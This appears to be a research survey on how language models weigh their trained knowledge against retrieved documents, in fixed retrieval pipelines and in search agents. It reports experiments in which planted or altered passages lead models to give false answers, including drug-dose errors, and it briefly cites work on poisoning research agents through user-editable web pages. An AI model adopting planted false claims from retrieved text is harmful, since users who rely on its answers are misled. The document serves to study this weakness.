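# How a language model's internal knowledge steers what it retrieves and believes

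## From a fixed retrieval pipeline to an agent that searches for itself

A large language model picks up facts as it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. For example, it can name Lima as the capital of Peru without being given a document. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its trained weights, or parameters, alone. This knowledge stops at the date when training stopped, and some of it is wrong. Many systems therefore fetch text from a collection of files or the web and add it to the model's input. This added text is called the *retrieved context*.

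A model's parametric knowledge can disagree with the documents it retrieves. For example, it may have learned that one person is president of a country and then retrieve a news report that names another. Early experiments, in which the model only wrote the answer, suggested that it follows the documents in such cases, so keeping the documents accurate would keep the answers accurate. Models now do the searching as well, so their parametric knowledge can also affect what they look for, what they open and when they stop.

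### One question, two designs

Before a system can look up the answer to "Who is the President of Peru?", somebody has to choose the documents it can search. This collection is the *corpus*, for instance all of Wikipedia or a company's files. The *index* is the searchable form of the corpus, and an engineer can replace it without retraining the model.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the fixed design *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and computed a vector for each, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. An encoder turns the question about Peru into a vector too, and the index returns the few chunks that match it best. The program adds these chunks to the question and passes both to a language model, the generator,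 which writes the answer. Retrieval happens once, with the user's own words as the query, and nothing in the generator affects which chunks are retrieved.

A *search agent* is a model that writes its own queries, chooses what to open and decides when to stop. Given the same question, it may not search at all, because it can already produce a name. If it does search, it might enter "president of Peru 2026" or the name it would have given without searching. It gets back a list of titles and snippets, may open a news report or an encyclopedia page, and may search again. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes each turn as written reasoning, then a query, then a set of passages that are added to the model's input. The cycle repeats until the model judges that it has enough information. The full record of one search, from first query to answer, is a *trajectory*.

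*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two designs by who decides the order of steps. In a pipeline, a designer fixes the order in advance, including any loops. In an agent, the model decides the order as it runs. Both designs are in commercial use. OpenAI offers developers a quick mode that sends the user's query straight to the search tool, and an agentic mode in which a reasoning model manages the search. In its *Web search* guide, OpenAI recommends a reasoning model such as GPT-6 Astra for questions that need several sources, because it can refine its searches as it reads.

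### What happened when researchers swapped the index

Two experiments with fixed pipelines did much to establish that the corpus controls the answer. Both are now of historical interest because they used far weaker models than those of 2026.

Lewis and colleagues built their index from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They built a second one from a December 2016 copy, listed 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates, and used each index to ask the system template questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" Peru's president was Pedro Pablo Kuczynski at the first date and Martín Vizcarra at the second. With the matching index, the system got 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders right. With the wrong index, it got 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders right. The weights were the same throughout, so answers that came from the weights alone would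 not have changed with the index. The system may have done better on the 2016 leaders with the wrong index because the 2018 copy of Wikipedia still included information about former leaders.

Even this system relied partly on parametric knowledge. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

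Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, repeated the swap with a larger, 11-billion-parameter model. They collected fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott played for (Arsenal, then Everton). They trained the model on 248 of these questions using one year's answers, tested it on 806 others, and changed the Wikipedia index without further training. For comparison, they trained T5, a model of similar size, to answer *closed-book*, without any documents.

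| Answers used in training | Index at test time | Atlas: matches 2017 answer | Atlas: matches 2020 answer | Closed-book T5: 2017 / 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7% | 1.5% | 12.1% / 2.9% |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2% | 53.1% | 12.1% / 2.9% |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% / 3.6% |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5% | 60.5% | 4.8% / 3.6% |

When the 2020 index replaced the 2017 one, the answers changed with it, but the model still gave the 2017 answer to about one question in ten. Some of these answers may come from the model's memory, and others from 2020 articles that include older facts, such as Walcott's years at Arsenal. The design cannot separate these two causes.

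The closed-book column matters more for what one can conclude today. Without retrieval, T5 could answer about an eighth of the 2017 questions, even after training on examples from that year. Such a model has little knowledge that could conflict with a document, so when its answers follow the index, this shows that it can read. What this implies for a model that could recite most of the answers unaided is much less clear. The generator used by Lewis and colleagues was even smaller than T5, at 400 million parameters.

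There were early signs that the result did not generalise well. *SituatedQA* (2021) repeated the test on a broader range of questions whose answers had changed after 2018. Replacing a 2018 Wikipedia with one from February 2021 raised accuracy on these questions from 7.2% to 11.5%, and further training on newer data raised it to 17.2%. Because this system copied its answers from the passages, its errors came from finding the wrong passage or picking the wrong words in it, not from simply reciting memory. Larger models had a different problem. *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (2022) gave Google results to Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The results helped, but questions about events after its training remained substantially harder, which the paper links to conflict between the evidence and what the model had learned.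 Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues found in *RealTime QA* (2022) that GPT-3 often updated its answer from new documents, but tended to return an outdated one when the documents were insufficient.

In a fixed pipeline, changing the corpus still changes a current model's answers. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, enlarged a web index from one part to seven and asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 400 questions twice with each index. Answers differed in meaning between the two indexes 21.1% of the time, but they also differed 10.9% of the time when the index stayed the same, so the change in corpus accounts for about 10 points. On 40 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the small index and a different one both times with the large index. Accuracy changed by only 1.5 points because gains and losses nearly cancelled, so accuracy alone would not show most of these differences.

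### Why a readable corpus mattered for oversight

Lewis and colleagues pointed out that their index, because it consists of raw text, is "human-readable" and "human-writable", an advantage largely separate from accuracy. Someone responsible for a medical system can read the documents, delete a withdrawn guideline, and log which passages the model received before each answer. An auditor can't find and delete a sentence in a model's weights, and correcting them usually requires more training. Tang and colleagues note that this training requires access that the makers of closed models do not give, and that it can damage the model's existing abilities.

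Izacard and colleagues suspected that some questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, were on the web pages in their index, so a high score might reflect copying. They estimated that 2.8% of the questions had leaked, removed the suspect passages from the search results and ran the model again. The score fell from 56.4% to 55.8%. If the model had learned those pages in training, the leak would have been much harder to detect and even harder to remove.

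Their inspection also exposed a weakness in the argument. Of 50 correctly answered questions they checked by hand, 28% had come with no passage that obviously helped. Some of these were no doubt lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. Still, a log of passages shows only what the model received, which can be much more than what it used.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) observe in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that the corpus in RAG is typically static, with known sources and few people able to write to it. An agent that searches the live web instead draws on pages that change daily, some of which anyone can edit.

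### A notation for the search

It helps to write down where the corpus enters and where the model does. Let $x$ be the question, $C$ the corpus, $\theta$ the model's weights and $a$ an answer. For a fixed pipeline,

$$P(a \mid x, C) = \sum_{z} R(z \mid x, C)\; p_\theta(a \mid x, z)$$

Here $z$ is a set of passages, $R(z \mid x, C)$ is the chance that the retriever returns it for this question, and $p_\theta(a \mid x, z)$ is the chance that the model answers $a$ after reading it. The first factor depends on the corpus and the second on the model. The original RAG formula is similar but sums over the individual documents that the retriever ranks highest.

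For an agent the sum runs over trajectories. Let $h_t$ be everything in the model's input before turn $t$, so that $h_1$ is just the question. In each turn the model decides to go on, writes a query $q_t$, gets back documents $D_t$, of which it sees titles and snippets at first, and opens a selection $o_t$. All of this joins the input and makes $h_{t+1}$. After $T$ searches the model stops and answers:

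$$P(a \mid x, C) = \sum_{\tau} \left[ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(\text{go on} \mid h_t)\; p_\theta(q_t \mid h_t)\; R(D_t \mid q_t, C)\; p_\theta(o_t \mid h_t, q_t, D_t) \right] p_\theta(\text{stop} \mid h_{T+1})\; p_\theta(a \mid h_{T+1})$$

The symbol $\tau$ stands for a trajectory, and the number of searches $T$ varies between trajectories. When $T = 0$, the bracket disappears and the model answers closed-book, with probability $p_\theta(a \mid x)$. Researchers use this probability to measure the *prior*, meaning which answer a model favours, and how strongly, before it sees evidence.

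The corpus still enters only through $R$, while every other factor now depends on $\theta$. A *corpus swap*, which replaces $C$ and keeps the question and model fixed, can therefore change the answer only if it changes the documents returned for the queries the model writes.

As an invented example, suppose an editor corrects a page, the retriever returns that page for 80% of suitable queries, and the model repeats the correction 90% of the time after reading it. In a pipeline, the correction reaches the answer in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. If an agent searches 90% of the time, and opens the page 70% of the time when it appears, the correction reaches the answer in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 45%, of cases with a single search. This calculation leaves out the agent's main advantage over a pipeline with one retrieval, which is that it can search again after a bad query. A second or third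 search may more than make up the difference.

For facts that change over days or weeks, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) finds that the main bottleneck comes after retrieval, in how models use the evidence they already have. The study used only 144 English questions.

### The retriever has knowledge of its own

$R$ is nearly neutral when the retriever only matches words. But retrievers that compare vectors are built on language models, so their training also affects what they retrieve.

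Reichman and Heck (2024), in *Dense Passage Retrieval*, studied the type of retriever that the 2020 RAG system used. They overwrote facts in the underlying language model with false ones, then checked whether training it as a retriever restored the original facts. Depending on the editing method, 81% to 100% of the removed facts were still missing after training. They concluded that the base model's knowledge limits what the retriever can find. That conclusion may be too general. Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025), in *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, repeated other parts of the study, though not the fact removal. They found the same pattern for this retriever but not for Contriever, the kind used in Atlas, or for a retriever built on a Llama model.

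*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It used pairs of one-sentence passages that differed only in the answer. One passage gave the answer recorded in a database of facts, and the other gave an alternative of the same type. For each pair, the study measured how much more probability the retriever's own language model assigned to the recorded answer when given no passage, and compared this with the retriever's scores for the two passages. In all eight retrievers, a stronger preference for an answer correlated with a higher score for the passage containing it, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. The correlations remained positive, at 0.13 to 0.30, even when the passage with the expected answer stated the wrong relation.

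For the question about Peru, a retriever trained while Vizcarra was in office could therefore rank an old article about him above a newer one about his successor. How often this happens in a real collection is unknown, because the test sentences came from templates and the sample contained only cases where the retriever's model already preferred the recorded answer.

### Three kinds of conflict

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) divides conflicts between sources of knowledge into three kinds, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses this division. In a *context-memory conflict*, the retrieved text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, as when a news report names a new president and the model learned the old one. In an *inter-context conflict*, the retrieved passages contradict one another, as when one article was written before an election and another after it. In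 an *intra-memory conflict*, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, and it gives different names when a user rewords the question. Researchers have mostly created these conflicts artificially, by generating false or misleading passages, and the 2024 survey warns that the findings might not carry over to documents from real searches.

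## When a supplied passage contradicts what the model remembers

The simplest way to study a conflict between memory and evidence is to remove the search step. A researcher chooses both the question $x$ and the passage $z$, and the model only has to answer. The test compares $p_\theta(a \mid x, z)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the passage, with the closed-book probability $p_\theta(a \mid x)$.

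### How researchers build a conflict

The researcher first asks the model a question without any documents and records the answer. Next, the researcher prepares *counter-evidence*, a text that supports a different answer, either by editing a real passage or by having a language model write a new one. The model then gets the question again with this text in its input. Its reply may match the remembered answer, the answer in the text, or neither.

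A single correct answer doesn't establish that a model knows something, because it may have guessed. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) asks each of five models every multiple-choice question five times without evidence before adding the conflicting passage.

The *adoption rate* is how often a planted claim that reached the model appears in its final answer. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without tools, so it counts only cases where the passage displaced something the model knew. Many papers use a different measure, the memorization ratio:

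$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies that give the original answer and $p_s$ is the share that give the substitute from the passage. The ratio leaves out replies that give neither, which can be a third of the total. Another weakness, which *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, is that a low ratio can mean either that the model followed the passage over an answer it had learned or that it had never learned the original answer.

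### Swapped names

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages so that the text contradicted what a model remembered. Their program replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the American declaration of war in 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

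Their main models were versions of T5, trained to answer Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. After the swap, these models rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. They gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and up to 75% when the researchers had trained them on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. The remaining replies matched neither answer.

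Larger models relied more on memory. On questions whose answers had also occurred in training, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. The ratio fell when the passages used in training were better. A model that often trains on passages without the answer has to produce it from its weights, and it apparently keeps doing so even when a passage contains an answer.

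These results are hard to interpret because Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly when given the original passage, and did not check whether it could answer them without the passage. A model that had only copied "Germany" from the passage therefore counted as knowing the fact. This may explain why the ratio was 27.1% for test questions whose answers had occurred in training but only 1.5% for the others.

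Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) objected in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* that practical systems read many passages, not one. They used Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based model that processes up to 100 passages separately and combines them as it writes the answer. When they swapped the name in every passage, the memorization ratio was only 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

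The figures suggest that training affected the model's reliance on memory more than the number of passages it was given at test time. On Natural Questions, a model trained with 100 passages per question and then given only one had a ratio of 1.5%, while a model trained and tested with one passage had a ratio of 14.1%. At least one of the 100 retrieved passages contained the answer almost 90% of the time, compared with about half the time for a single passage, so the model trained with 100 had learned that copying usually works.

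However, a model that follows its documents in a name-swap test may only be picking out a name of the right type, without understanding what the passage says. Chen and colleagues also edited passages so that they no longer supported the original answer, for instance by changing "won" to "did not win". When they negated every sentence containing the answer, the model still gave that answer 71% of the time.

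The balance changed when the passages disagreed with one another. When Chen and colleagues swapped the name in a random half of the passages that contained it, the model gave the original answer more often than the substitute, both on Natural Questions (52% against 25%) and on TriviaQA (59% against 15%). They concluded that the model relies on parametric knowledge to resolve such conflicts. Part of the preference may have arisen because they chose the substitutes at random. The model favoured the original less when they used more realistic substitutes, such as an answer from an outdated corpus.

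### Fluent counter-evidence

Swapping a name in a passage often leaves clues to the original. If a program replaces Washington, D.C. with London in a sentence about the American capital, the sentence may still mention the Washington Monument. Human raters judged 84% of the passages altered by Longpre and colleagues to be grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals. The raters did not check whether the rest of the text still fitted the new name. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models rejected such passages simply because the swaps had damaged the text.

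They therefore had ChatGPT write the counter-evidence from scratch. They first asked each of eight models for an answer and the background knowledge behind it. For example, if a model answered that Paris was the capital of the Kingdom of France, ChatGPT wrote a passage that placed the royal palace in Néma and cited an official government website. A separate model checked that each text supported its answer. The researchers also gave each model its own background text as evidence and dropped any question on which the model changed its answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works in the Wikidata database, GPT-4 changed 3.9% of its answers and Vicuna-33B, an open model, changed 16.6%.

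When a passage had been altered by swapping names, the models mostly kept the answer they remembered, as in the earlier work. When the only text they got was fluent counter-evidence, they mostly adopted its answer. But when Xie and colleagues supplied one text for each side, the models tended to keep the answer they already had. The researchers call this confirmation bias, and it matches what Chen and colleagues saw when they altered half the passages.

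Models in this experiment were sometimes right to adopt the counter-evidence. Xie and colleagues kept questions that a model had answered wrongly, because wrong answers are also stored in its weights, and GPT-4 got almost half of PopQA wrong without documents. For those questions, the counter-evidence sometimes contained the correct answer. The experiment measures how readily models change their answers, but not whether they do so when they should.

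### How confidence and the size of the error matter

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated the two cases. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the passage by varying amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. A name such as Bob Green became Rob Greene, then the invented Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface.

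When a model's closed-book answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the passage was right and the closed-book answer was wrong, both models switched to the correct answer about 90% of the time. One model can therefore be much better than another at rejecting false passages without being noticeably worse at accepting true ones. All six models in the study are now far behind the best available.

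Models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for a certain kind of agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to match a passage that gave 30 or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Longpre and colleagues had seen a cruder version of this effect. When they replaced a number in a passage with a name, their model still gave the original number at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data.

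In all six sets of questions, the model also used the passage less when it was more confident in its closed-book answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability that the model assigned to the words of that answer. A person reasoning by Bayes' rule would behave in broadly the same way, because a surprising claim needs better support.

### Why the older results seemed to disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in experimental design. The table shows the experiments with comparable percentages. The first three rows are for Natural Questions, and the last two cover only questions that the model had answered correctly closed-book.

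| Experiment | Text in the input | Original or remembered answer | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | One passage, name swapped | 17% | 47% |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 passages, name swapped in all | 2.4% | 64.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 passages, name swapped in half of those that contain it | 52% | 25% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o | One passage, answer altered | 32.7% | 60.8% |
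| Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus | One passage, answer altered | 58.5% | 31.3% |

The first two experiments used small models with different training, which accounts for much of the difference between their results. Xie and colleagues used chat models that could follow instructions, and removed the contradictions that a name swap leaves in a passage. Wu and colleagues included absurd errors along with subtle ones, which lowers the average adoption rate. The third row differs from the second mainly because some of the text supported the original answer. Including supporting text made a large difference across the studies, and a real search often returns such a mixture.

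### The task decides which source should win

In all these experiments, the passage was meant to supply the answer, but passages can serve other purposes. Someone who asks a model to copy a contract clause wants the exact words, even if they are wrong, while someone who asks it to check a rumour wants it to use what it knows.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts fixed and changed the task. They took questions with two documented answers and asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. One question was about the main occupation in the village of Kodimunai, which one source gives as fishing and another as fields such as IT, medicine and engineering.

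The model then received a passage that agreed with its answer, a plausible passage that supported the other documented answer, or an implausible passage that GPT-4o had written. Depending on the task, it had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer only from the passage, ignore the passage and answer from memory, or combine the passage with its memory. In a fifth task, it received two conflicting passages and had to report both answers.

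Conflict between the passage and the model's memory hardly affected copying, but it generally lowered performance on the other tasks. When told to answer only from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory. When told to answer from memory, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. It therefore relied too much on memory in the first task and too much on the passage in the second.

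For the score that fell to 33.7%, a "correct" answer is the one the model accepted earlier. Switching to the plausible contradiction broke the instruction, but it might be sensible in ordinary use because the contradiction came from a real source. The method for identifying a model's beliefs is also imperfect, because models tend to agree with answers put to them. Sun and colleagues required consistent replies to reduce this problem, but GPT-5.2 still failed to give its supposed belief about one time in ten, even when the passage supported it.

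Adding an argument to a passage can make it more persuasive. When Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, had to follow the passage, an added explanation of why the passage's answer was right raised its score from 70.2% to 85.5%. When the model had to use its memory instead, the same addition lowered its score from 25.7% to 4.1%. Repeating the original passage until it was equally long also helped models follow it, and it hurt their scores on the memory task less. Any method that only makes a model trust its documents more will similarly hurt its performance on tasks that depend on memory.

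Conflict can also affect the grading of such experiments. Researchers often have a language model decide whether a reply matches the reference answer. In a sample of 50 replies, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case the reference answer was that toothache can be treated at home. The reply agreed but recommended sandpaper and motor oil as treatments, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

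### Do "three regimes" predict anything?

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier researchers had studied three different situations without distinguishing them. In Regime 1, the model receives a single document, and whether it adopts the document's answer depends largely on the document's quality. In Regime 2, the model's own answer competes with the document's, for instance because the model has already stated its answer, and the outcome depends most on how well the model knows the fact. In Regime 3, the task specifies which source to use, and that instruction determines which one the model follows.

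Almost any past result will fit one of these descriptions, so a better test is whether they predict new results. Jeripity Venkata divided 450 PopQA questions into three groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. He gave five models a false sentence of the form "The director of this film is that person". In the Regime 2 test, the model answered the question first and then received the false sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. In the Regime 3 test, which used 100 of the questions, he told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

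The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. For the first two tests it compares the least and most viewed subjects.

| Model | Regime 1: obscure / famous | Regime 2: obscure / famous | Regime 3: told to use memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 98.7% | 95.3% / 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% / 97.3% | 96.0% / 94.5% | 11.8% |
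| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% / 94.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% / 72.0% | 84.6% / 53.8% | 50.6% |

The framework predicts that fame should matter little in Regime 1 and a lot in Regime 2. The results for Claude, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek matched this prediction, with the same questions and false sentences used in both tests. This supports the framework, since the results could have contradicted it.

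The other results fit less well. Fame made a 23-point difference for Llama in Regime 1 and almost none for Gemini in Regime 2. Jeripity Venkata also tried a weaker version of Regime 2, in which a single message contained the model's earlier answer followed by the false sentence. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time, whether or not the subject was famous. He suggests that such prompts may belong to Regime 1. But if he assigns experiments to regimes based on their results, he can't use the regimes to predict those results.

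*ClashEval* independently tested models in the setup of Regime 1, with one passage and no prior commitment to an answer. Yet in all six sets of questions, the models relied less on the passage when they were more confident. The central claim about Regime 1, that the document's coherence decides whether the model follows it, also remains untested within the framework. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that his own experiments used only one kind of sentence.

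Some of the apparent effect of fame could come from whether the model had learned the fact at all, which the main analysis did not control for. Models are more likely to have learned facts about famous subjects, and these models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without documents. In the single-message test, Llama adopted the false answer for 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but only 56.6% of those it had got right.

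The framework's account of earlier work also contains errors. Jeripity Venkata reports that models in the study by Longpre and colleagues ignored the document about 47% of the time. In the figures that Chen and colleagues reprinted, models gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time, so he seems to have reversed the meaning of the number. One of the four contradictions he tries to resolve appears to compare the paper by Xie and colleagues with itself, because one reference is mislabelled. He also attributes the low memorization ratio with 100 passages to the volume of evidence, but the ratio was just as low when a model trained with 100 passages received only one.

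Scoring may also be a problem. His program looked for the names in each model's reply, but the paper does not explain how it scored a reply that mentioned both, for example to correct the false one. If it counted such replies as adoption, the near-perfect rates in Regime 1 would be too high. Xie and colleagues had switched to multiple choice to avoid this ambiguity.

The framework is therefore more useful as a list of conditions to control than as a theory of what models will do. Its clearest result is that every model gave the false answer 100% of the time when told to use only the document, while GPT-5.5 gave it 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. GPT-5.5's low rate seems to conflict with GPT-5.2's poor score on the memory task, but the experiments differed in more than the model. Jeripity Venkata used a bare false sentence and a warning about errors, while Sun and colleagues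 used a real passage supporting a documented answer. Neither study shows how much each difference contributed.

### Size, wording and facts that change

*Memory vs. Context?* tested how far such results depend on the choice of model and prompt. It covered 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, as Longpre and colleagues had also found. Some small models had appeared to follow the prompt only because they did not know the fact. For example, several could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt contained no conflicting statement.

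Other patterns were less consistent. 17 of the 31 models relied on memory clearly more often for countries that people write about frequently. This effect did not appear in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, perhaps because they were trained on so much text that they learned the rarer countries well too. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, reduced the use of memory by an average of 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family but increased it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

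The wording of the question could matter more than any of these. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question-and-answer format with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. A single percentage for how much a model relies on its context is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave with another prompt.

The study also complicates Xie and colleagues' explanation of their result. A coherent passage of about 120 tokens (word fragments) made every model more likely to give the false answer than a single sentence did. But in one older model, Pythia-2.8B, adding an unrelated paragraph about plant cells after the false sentence raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, this kind of filler often lowered it. So in at least some models, the effects of length and position can look like the effect of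 good evidence.

Popularity may not be the best guide to which facts resist correction. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes experiments with DynamicQA, a 2024 dataset that separates fixed facts from facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. A contradicting passage shifted a model's answers less for changeable facts than for fixed ones, even though one might expect a model to be less certain about changeable facts and so easier to persuade. Changeability predicted persuasion better than popularity did, but both effects are modest. Jeripity Venkata quotes correlations from the original paper of 0.27 in size for changeability and 0.10 for popularity.

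This result is awkward for retrieval, because people most need current documents for facts that can change, such as who is president of Peru. Part of the explanation might be the measure, which tracks how far a passage shifts the model's whole distribution of answers. If the model already gave the new answer 30% of the time, the passage can shift that distribution less than if the model gave it 1% of the time. But if this were the main reason, the spread of the model's closed-book answers should also predict persuasion, and the quoted correlation for that is almost exactly zero.

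Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect in his own 450 questions, measuring instability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, and found none. Most of his questions were about fixed facts, such as who directed a film, and he counted edits to the whole entry, many of which had nothing to do with the fact in question. The effect may therefore hold only for facts that actually change.

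Artificial conflicts may also make models look more resistant to supplied text than they are. Augenstein's group compared such tests with DRUID, a dataset of real claims and retrieved evidence. In DRUID, conflicts between memory and context were rarer, and models less often moved away from what their context supported. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues with similar results. Models corrected themselves more reliably with real documents than artificial tests had suggested, though they were still more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text.

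### What happens inside the model

A model's answer does not show whether it came from the supplied passage or from memory. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage claiming that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, which is a myth. A model that answers "no" may have noticed the error, or it may have ignored the passage and recited what it remembered. Asking the model to write out how it resolved the conflict does not settle which of these happened. When the researchers corrupted these explanations, the final answer was highly sensitive to the change in Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in the Claude models they tested.

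Some researchers therefore look at the model's internal computation. A language model processes text in layers, each containing many *attention heads*. A head selects information from some positions in the text and passes it to others. Jin and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Sun and colleagues, identified context heads, which mainly promote the answer in the passage, and memory heads, which mainly promote the remembered answer. For the prompt about Poland, a context head would tend to raise the probability of "London" and a memory head that of "Warsaw".

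*Memory vs. Context?* used the logit lens, which translates each layer's output into a prediction of the next word. In every model family, the remembered answer and the passage's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

According to *Memory vs. Context?*, Li and colleagues (2025) found that slight changes in the degree of conflict could turn a context head into a memory head or the reverse. Switching off the memory heads may therefore not always make a model follow its documents. The effects of changing several heads also did not simply add up, so altering a single head may not reliably push a model towards either source.

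This is probably because the names describe only a head's main effect. Suppose that, on one set of prompts, a head adds slightly more to the score of "Warsaw" than to the score of "London". Researchers would label it a memory head. A longer passage changes what the head attends to and what it receives from earlier layers, which can be enough to make it add more to "London" instead. If so, the label describes how the head behaves on the prompts used to test it. Methods that intervene on heads or on the choice of words have to account for these changes.

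### The model never chose the passage

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the text and gave it to the model. This let them compare answers with and without a conflict, but it also removed most of the decisions a search agent makes. An agent answers from the input $h_{T+1}$, which depends on the model's own earlier queries and choices, rather than from a fixed passage $z$.

An adoption rate measured with fixed passages therefore may not apply to an agent, which may never open the page that would correct it. Experiments that corrupt live search results are closer to this situation because the agent still decides what to search for.

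The mix of evidence may also differ when an agent runs its own searches. Models were most open to correction when the input contained only counter-evidence, and they favoured their remembered answer when the input also contained support for it. The researcher controls this mix in a fixed-passage test, but an agent partly determines it, since a query that contains the remembered answer is likely to return pages that mention it.

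## How the model's beliefs shape its search queries

The formula for agents has two factors that apply before each retrieval: the probability that the model searches, $p_\theta(\text{go on} \mid h_t)$, and the probability that it writes a particular query, $p_\theta(q_t \mid h_t)$. Before the first search, the model has only the question and its instructions, so anything else in the first query comes from its weights. Later queries can also draw on retrieved documents, which makes it harder to tell where an idea came from.

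### Deciding whether to search

We would expect a sensible agent to search when it is unsure and answer from memory when it is confident. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested this on seven models with trivia questions, such as which beverage Pope Clement VIII recognised as a Christian drink in 1592. They measured each model's confidence in its answer both by asking the model to state it and by comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked whether its answer was correct. In a separate conversation, they repeated the question, offered the model a search tool that would give "reliably correct answers", and told it to use the tool only if it was unsure.

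There is no single correct level of confidence at which to search, so Pal and colleagues checked only whether a model searched more often as its confidence fell. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no relation. Most correlations were moderately positive, but they were close to zero for Mistral Small when it stated its confidence and for Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers measured confidence from probabilities. Models often failed to search even when their measured confidence was near zero.

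Pal and colleagues accept that both methods of measuring confidence may miss the confidence a model acts on, and that a model may not have one fixed level of confidence. Either way, measuring a model's confidence in advance doesn't reliably predict when it will search. Current models may do better, because the seven tested are old and the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap when models could decline to answer. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they mostly kept answering even when a wrong answer carried a large penalty. This is only indirect evidence about searching, because an agent can still answer after it searches.

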